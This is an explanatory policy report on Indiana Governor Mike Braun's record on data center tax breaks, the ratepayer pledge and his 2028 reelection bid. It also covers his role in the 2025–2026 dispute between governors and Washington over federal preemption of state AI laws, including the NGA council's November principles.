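Tax abatements for Amazon's data center campus near New Carlisle, an investment of more than $11 billion, cost St. Joseph County $38 million in property tax revenue in the first half of 2026. Randy Figg, a county councilman who voted for the abatements in 2024, told Gerber that he regretted it. Economic development officials had indicated that Amazon would walk away without the abatements, but he now doubts that.

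Kokomo offers some evidence that he is right to. The city told Digital Realty it would get no local tax abatement for a 476-acre campus, and the company accepted. Kokomo expects $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once the project is complete in 2033. One deal does not prove that every developer would accept such terms, but Justin Ross, a public finance economist at Indiana University, says local officials have gained bargaining power as demand for AI has grown and fewer counties have allowed the projects.

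Braun's own property tax law has also pushed local officials in this direction, because officials who are losing revenue have less reason to give it away. The law will cost cities and counties more than $1.4 billion by the end of 2028, according to the legislature's fiscal analysts, and about $100 million of that will come from St. Joseph County.

Indiana still exempts qualifying data centers from state sales tax, and they can receive further incentives from the Indiana Economic Development Corporation, which exists to attract such investment. The state has granted data center operators $825 million in sales and use tax exemptions since 2019, according to Inside INdiana Business' *State report details $825M in data center tax breaks* (2026). If the companies are too rich to need help from a county, they probably don't need it from the state either. Governors or governors-elect in all four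 bordering states have paused their sales tax exemptions or backed efforts to scale them back, according to Inside INdiana Business' *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?* (2026).

It is unknown whether Indiana's data center tax exemptions pay for themselves. A state study released around the start of December 2026 lacked the evidence to determine their full financial impact (Beck and Cassel, *Indiana is offering millions in data center tax breaks*, 2026). Ed DeLaney, a Democratic state representative, called the study "a very good starting point" but asked for a legislative hearing and limits on the tax breaks (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Rep. Ed DeLaney calls for hearing on Indiana data center study*, 2026).

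### The ratepayer pledge

Data centers can raise electricity prices for other ratepayers, the customers who pay a utility's regulated rates. A utility may build power plants and lines to serve a large new data center and spread the cost across all its customers. If the data center uses less power than expected, other customers can end up paying for equipment they did not need.

Trump introduced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026 to answer this complaint, with Amazon, Google and OpenAI among the first signers. In July Braun and 22 other governors joined an expanded version. The companies commit to build or buy the extra generation and infrastructure they need and to pay its full cost. They also commit to negotiate separate rates and to pay for the power and equipment brought online for them, even if they use less electricity than planned. The pledge also calls for them to make backup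 generators available during shortages and to invest in local jobs and training, according to WFYI's *Indiana governor signs Trump data center ratepayer protection pledge*.

On paper these terms address the problem well, especially the promise to pay for unused capacity. But WFYI describes no penalty for breaking them, and the governor's signature does not change electricity rates, which in Indiana requires a decision by the utility commission under state law. Most of the commitments also make sense only for a company that builds or powers data centers, so it is not clear what Braun himself promised to do. The pledge is best understood as a public standard that residents can hold companies and the governor to, and its force depends on the contracts and rates that follow.

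### State laws

The 2024 law on altered campaign media predates Braun's term. Of the bills he signed as governor, House Enrolled Act 1408 of 2026 comes close to regulating AI. It requires children under 16 to get a parent's consent before using social media apps that use addictive algorithms to select what users see next. Legislators had promised stronger protections after the death of Hailey Buzbee, a teenager from Fishers.

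The act places no general duties on companies that develop AI models, and it covers only companies that report more than $1 billion in revenue. Some senators worried that most of the dangerous behavior happens on smaller platforms, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *No vetoes expected from Indiana Gov. Mike Braun this year*.

Another 2026 law, House Enrolled Act 1042, covers cryptocurrency mining, which also uses large amounts of computing power. It stops local governments from restricting mining more tightly than other industries. Meanwhile, counties have continued to block data centers.

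Braun signed 101 bills in the first part of the 2026 signing period and expected to finish his second session without vetoing any. An Indiana governor has limited power to stop a bill because a simple majority in each chamber can override a veto.

### The 2028 campaign

Braun opened his reelection campaign on November 16, 2026, at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway Museum, a few hours after defending data centers at an energy conference. He started earlier than his two predecessors, who had announced in the summer of the year before the election. He promised to "listen to the customer" on household costs. Beck (2026) reports in *Mike Braun wants four more years as Indiana governor, focus on affordability* that the campaign centers on affordability and property tax relief.

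Braun starts from a weak position. One October poll put his approval at 38% and disapproval at 48%, and another put them at 35% and 47%. Two weeks before the announcement, Indiana Republicans had lost two statewide offices, a congressional seat and 21 seats in the legislature, and the party chair he had chosen resigned. Preston Wright, the Wells County Republican chairman, said he expected "more of the same" until the state had a new governor.

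Braun had $3.1 million on hand at the end of June and has raised at least $1.6 million in large contributions since. He has not said whether he wants Beckwith as his running mate again. Convention delegates will choose his running mate in summer 2028, as they did in 2024.

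## Who may regulate AI: Braun and the governors' dispute with Washington, 2025–2026

On May 22, 2025, in Braun's first months as governor, the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a moratorium that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted some laws, including general ones that treated AI like comparable technology, but set no federal rules to replace those it would have blocked. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said after voting for the bill that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

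Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill under budget rules that require only a simple majority but exclude provisions that have little effect on the federal budget. Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants. A state could receive part of $500 million in new grants only if it stopped enforcing its AI laws. Democrats warned that the wording also put at risk money from the existing $42 billion broadband program, which would have made the choice much harder for rural states.

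Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders on June 27 to remove the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the group, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). The governors praised the rest of the bill but said this "one small portion" threatened the states' work to protect people from misuse of AI. They cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah law that requires disclosure when someone is dealing with AI. They also objected that Congress was acting "without a thoughtful public debate," according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

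The list of signers published by the Republican Governors Association (RGA) does not include Braun or nine of the other 26 Republican governors. The missing signature does not show whether Braun supported or opposed the moratorium. Indiana also had less to lose than Arkansas or Utah, because its 2024 law on altered campaign media applies whether or not the image was made with AI and so might have qualified for the moratorium's exception for general laws.

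Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and add exceptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and moved to strip the moratorium from the bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Braun had left the Senate in January and had no vote. The margin overstates senators' support for keeping state AI laws, because even Cruz voted with the majority once the provision was clearly going to fail.

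### Trump's order and the White House framework

Trump took up the cause in a social media post in November 2025. He asked Congress for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and suggested putting it in the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed the idea, according to NAAG's *bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*. Congress left it out of the bill.

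On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump relied on lawsuits and grants, which the executive branch does control. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with those laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. Cruz had tried to impose much the same penalty through the Senate.

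Five organizations of state and local officials responded with NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, which defended the states' record of bipartisan laws on children, fraud and privacy. The signers included the national associations of state legislatures and mayors, but not the National Governors Association (NGA).

The White House followed in March 2026 with a framework for the law it wanted Congress to pass. It would have Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, states would lose the power to do three things:

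- regulate how companies develop AI, because development crosses state lines and affects national security;
- unduly burden lawful uses of AI;
- penalize developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. According to National Law Review, they would also keep control over zoning, including where AI infrastructure goes, and over their own use of AI. Indiana's counties could therefore probably keep their data center moratoriums.

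The framework is less clear about laws written specifically for AI. Utah's disclosure rule protects consumers, which the White House says states may do, but it applies only to AI, so it is hard to call a law of general applicability. Many of the state laws that governors most want to keep are of this kind, and whether they stayed in force would depend on how Congress worded the exception.

### The Great American AI Act

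On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, the most developed attempt to preempt state AI laws through legislation. WLF (2026), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, argued that any preemption would need such a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

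The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, but states could still regulate how people and companies use AI. In return, the largest developers would take on federal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft would not directly cover most businesses that only deploy AI. The draft would also extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal 2035, a provision that county governments support, according to NACo's *House Lawmakers Release Discussion Draft of Federal AI Governance Framework*.

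This would restrict the states much less than the 2025 moratorium. It would last three years instead of ten, cover only one kind of law, and replace some of what it displaced with federal oversight. The laws most at risk are probably those like California's 2025 act on frontier models, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Indiana has no comparable law. Its 2026 act on children's use of social media concerns how companies use algorithms, and would most likely remain in force.

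Trahan's fellow House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, Tech Times reported. A safety group said it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Those critics want stronger federal rules, while many governors are mainly concerned about what would happen to state rules, so a change that satisfies one group may not satisfy the other.

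By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that they might not act quickly. Late that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

Obernolte was more hopeful after the election, saying on November 22 that "we actually could get this done this year." *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026) reports that major pieces of the package had cleared their committees and were awaiting action on the House floor. They would then need to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, lapses and must be reintroduced.

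### Braun joins the NGA's leadership

Braun became vice chair of the NGA on August 1, 2026, at its summer meeting in Oklahoma City. Moore became chair the same day (Peck 2026, *NGA Announces New Executive Committee*). The vice chair usually becomes chair a year later, so Braun is likely to lead the association from summer 2027, when Congress may still be arguing about preemption.

Moore announced the AI group in an interview published on October 1 and said Braun would be a partner in developing an AI framework. Moore criticized Congress for leaving Washington without addressing AI. He also called Trump's meeting with AI executives that week a "billionaire boys club," ABC News reported. In the month before, governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had issued executive orders or taken other steps to set standards for AI.

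The group became the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Two Democrats, Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, lead it with two Republicans, Braun and Spencer Cox of Utah. The name sounds closer to the Trump administration's language than to Moore's complaints about it. That may have made it easier for Republican governors to join. The name also suits Braun, who has argued for data centers in Indiana by saying that China might otherwise get ahead.

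### The November principles

On November 22 the council published its principles. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) says the principles should help states build a shared approach and inform "the incoming Congress" as it writes a federal framework. That phrase suggests the governors expected the matter to run into 2027, despite what Obernolte hoped for in December.

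Under the governors' central principle, Washington would deal with national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. States would keep the flexibility to protect their residents and to govern how people and organizations use AI, within the states' own responsibilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). The governors also want federal leadership on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation.

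Drawing the line there makes practical sense because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. A state that regulates training in effect sets a rule for the whole country, while one that regulates how its hospitals or landlords use the model affects mostly its own residents. Some rules are harder to classify because they touch both training and use. If a state forbade chatbots from encouraging self-harm in conversations with children, it would call this a rule about use. But a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the state was regulating development. The council's wording is too general to settle such a case.

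The governors also want policy to "advance innovation AND protect the public." They argue that the United States will not win the technological race if the public does not trust AI or expect to benefit from it. This reverses the usual case against regulation by making public protection a condition of winning. Their argument is plausible in Indiana, where many counties have blocked data centers, although residents have objected more to electricity bills than to what AI models do.

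Another principle is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. As a senator in 2024, Braun had pressed the Labor Department on the same subject. States can do more on this principle without Congress than on any of the others, because they already run much of the country's job training.

The governors want safeguards to match credible risks for which there is evidence, and they want them reviewed regularly as the technology changes. This should keep legislators from writing rules for imagined dangers, but it could also delay action on a serious new risk, because the evidence may come only after the harm. How cautious the principle is in practice depends on what counts as credible.

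Federal and state rules should not duplicate or conflict with each other, and they should not favor large companies or keep small ones out of the market. Consistent rules help small companies compete, because start-ups often cannot afford the lawyers that large developers use to track differing laws. Both aims also give Congress an argument for preemption, the simplest way to remove conflicts between states.

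Under two more specific parts of the plan, which Bloomberg reported and Stanciuc repeats, independent reviewers would examine the safety of advanced AI models, and developers would have to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. These measures go well beyond Braun's Senate bills. By helping to lead the council, he has for the first known time put his name to duties on the companies that build models. The plan leaves open who would choose the reviewers and whether a bad review could stop a release.

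The principles and the Great American AI Act both give Washington the lead on AI development and leave use to the states, and the bill's audits resemble the council's independent reviews. But the bill would also suspend states' own rules for developers for three years. The governors accept federal leadership but warn against overreach, and say they will judge any preemption against the NGA's existing Principles of Federalism. A governor could therefore support most of the bill and still oppose the suspension, and the principles do not commit Braun to either position on it.

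### Braun's emphasis and his partners'

Braun's statement in the NGA release opens, "States are moving quickly to ensure our workforces and state governments are AI-ready." He argues for the states here by saying that they are already putting AI to work. He had also used the term "AI-ready" in April, in CICP's (2026) announcement of the launch of IN AI.

In the same release, Maryland Governor Wes Moore said that "humans must stay in control" and that workers should have a say in how employers introduce AI. Three days later, he tied federal inaction on AI to corruption and dark money (Curi, 2026, *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money*).

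Cox, a Republican like Braun, is a more useful comparison. He signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium. In February 2026 he backed the Trump administration's aim of American AI dominance but defended state safety laws and stressed the harm new technologies do to minors, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026). In the National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*, he described the aim of Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative as technology that "works for people, not the other way around." Cox has also cracked down on data center development, while Braun still supports the projects.

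Cox had resisted preemption before he came to the council, while Braun had a record of promoting AI. As a senator, Braun had heard the case for a single set of federal rules but did not say whether he agreed. The council's principles are the clearest position he has endorsed on the question since then, though he wrote them jointly with governors who already held stronger views.

### The critics and the governors' answer

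The sharpest criticism of the principles came the day after their release, in Charles's article for the conservative site Townhall. Its headline says governors admit they do not understand AI but demand a say in regulating it. The article includes a social media post in which Ahmad Shah Mohibi reports that the four governors conceded that government knows too little about AI to regulate it.

That concession is narrower than the headline suggests. It applies to government as a whole, including Congress and the White House, so it is a fair warning against detailed federal or state rules but no reason to prefer one to the other. The governors' best reply is that the plan's incident reports and independent reviews would give officials information they now lack, and its regular reviews would let them correct early mistakes. But legislators would still need some of that missing knowledge to decide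 what developers must report and what reviewers should test.

The older criticism is Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. A company that sells one AI product across the country may have to meet different definitions, notices and deadlines in each state, and the cost falls hardest on small firms. The four governors accept part of this complaint but dispute the remedy. On Bloomberg's weekend program, they jointly urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and asked it to work with states on national standards that avoid conflicting rules, Stanciuc reports.

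The governors' position was strongest against the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state AI laws for a decade and put nothing in their place. It is weaker against a bill that would require federal audits of the largest developers and let states keep their powers over how AI is used. There, the governors have to show that state rules on development add something the audits would miss. California could point to its own law on frontier models, but Indiana has no such law, so Braun would have to argue from principle.
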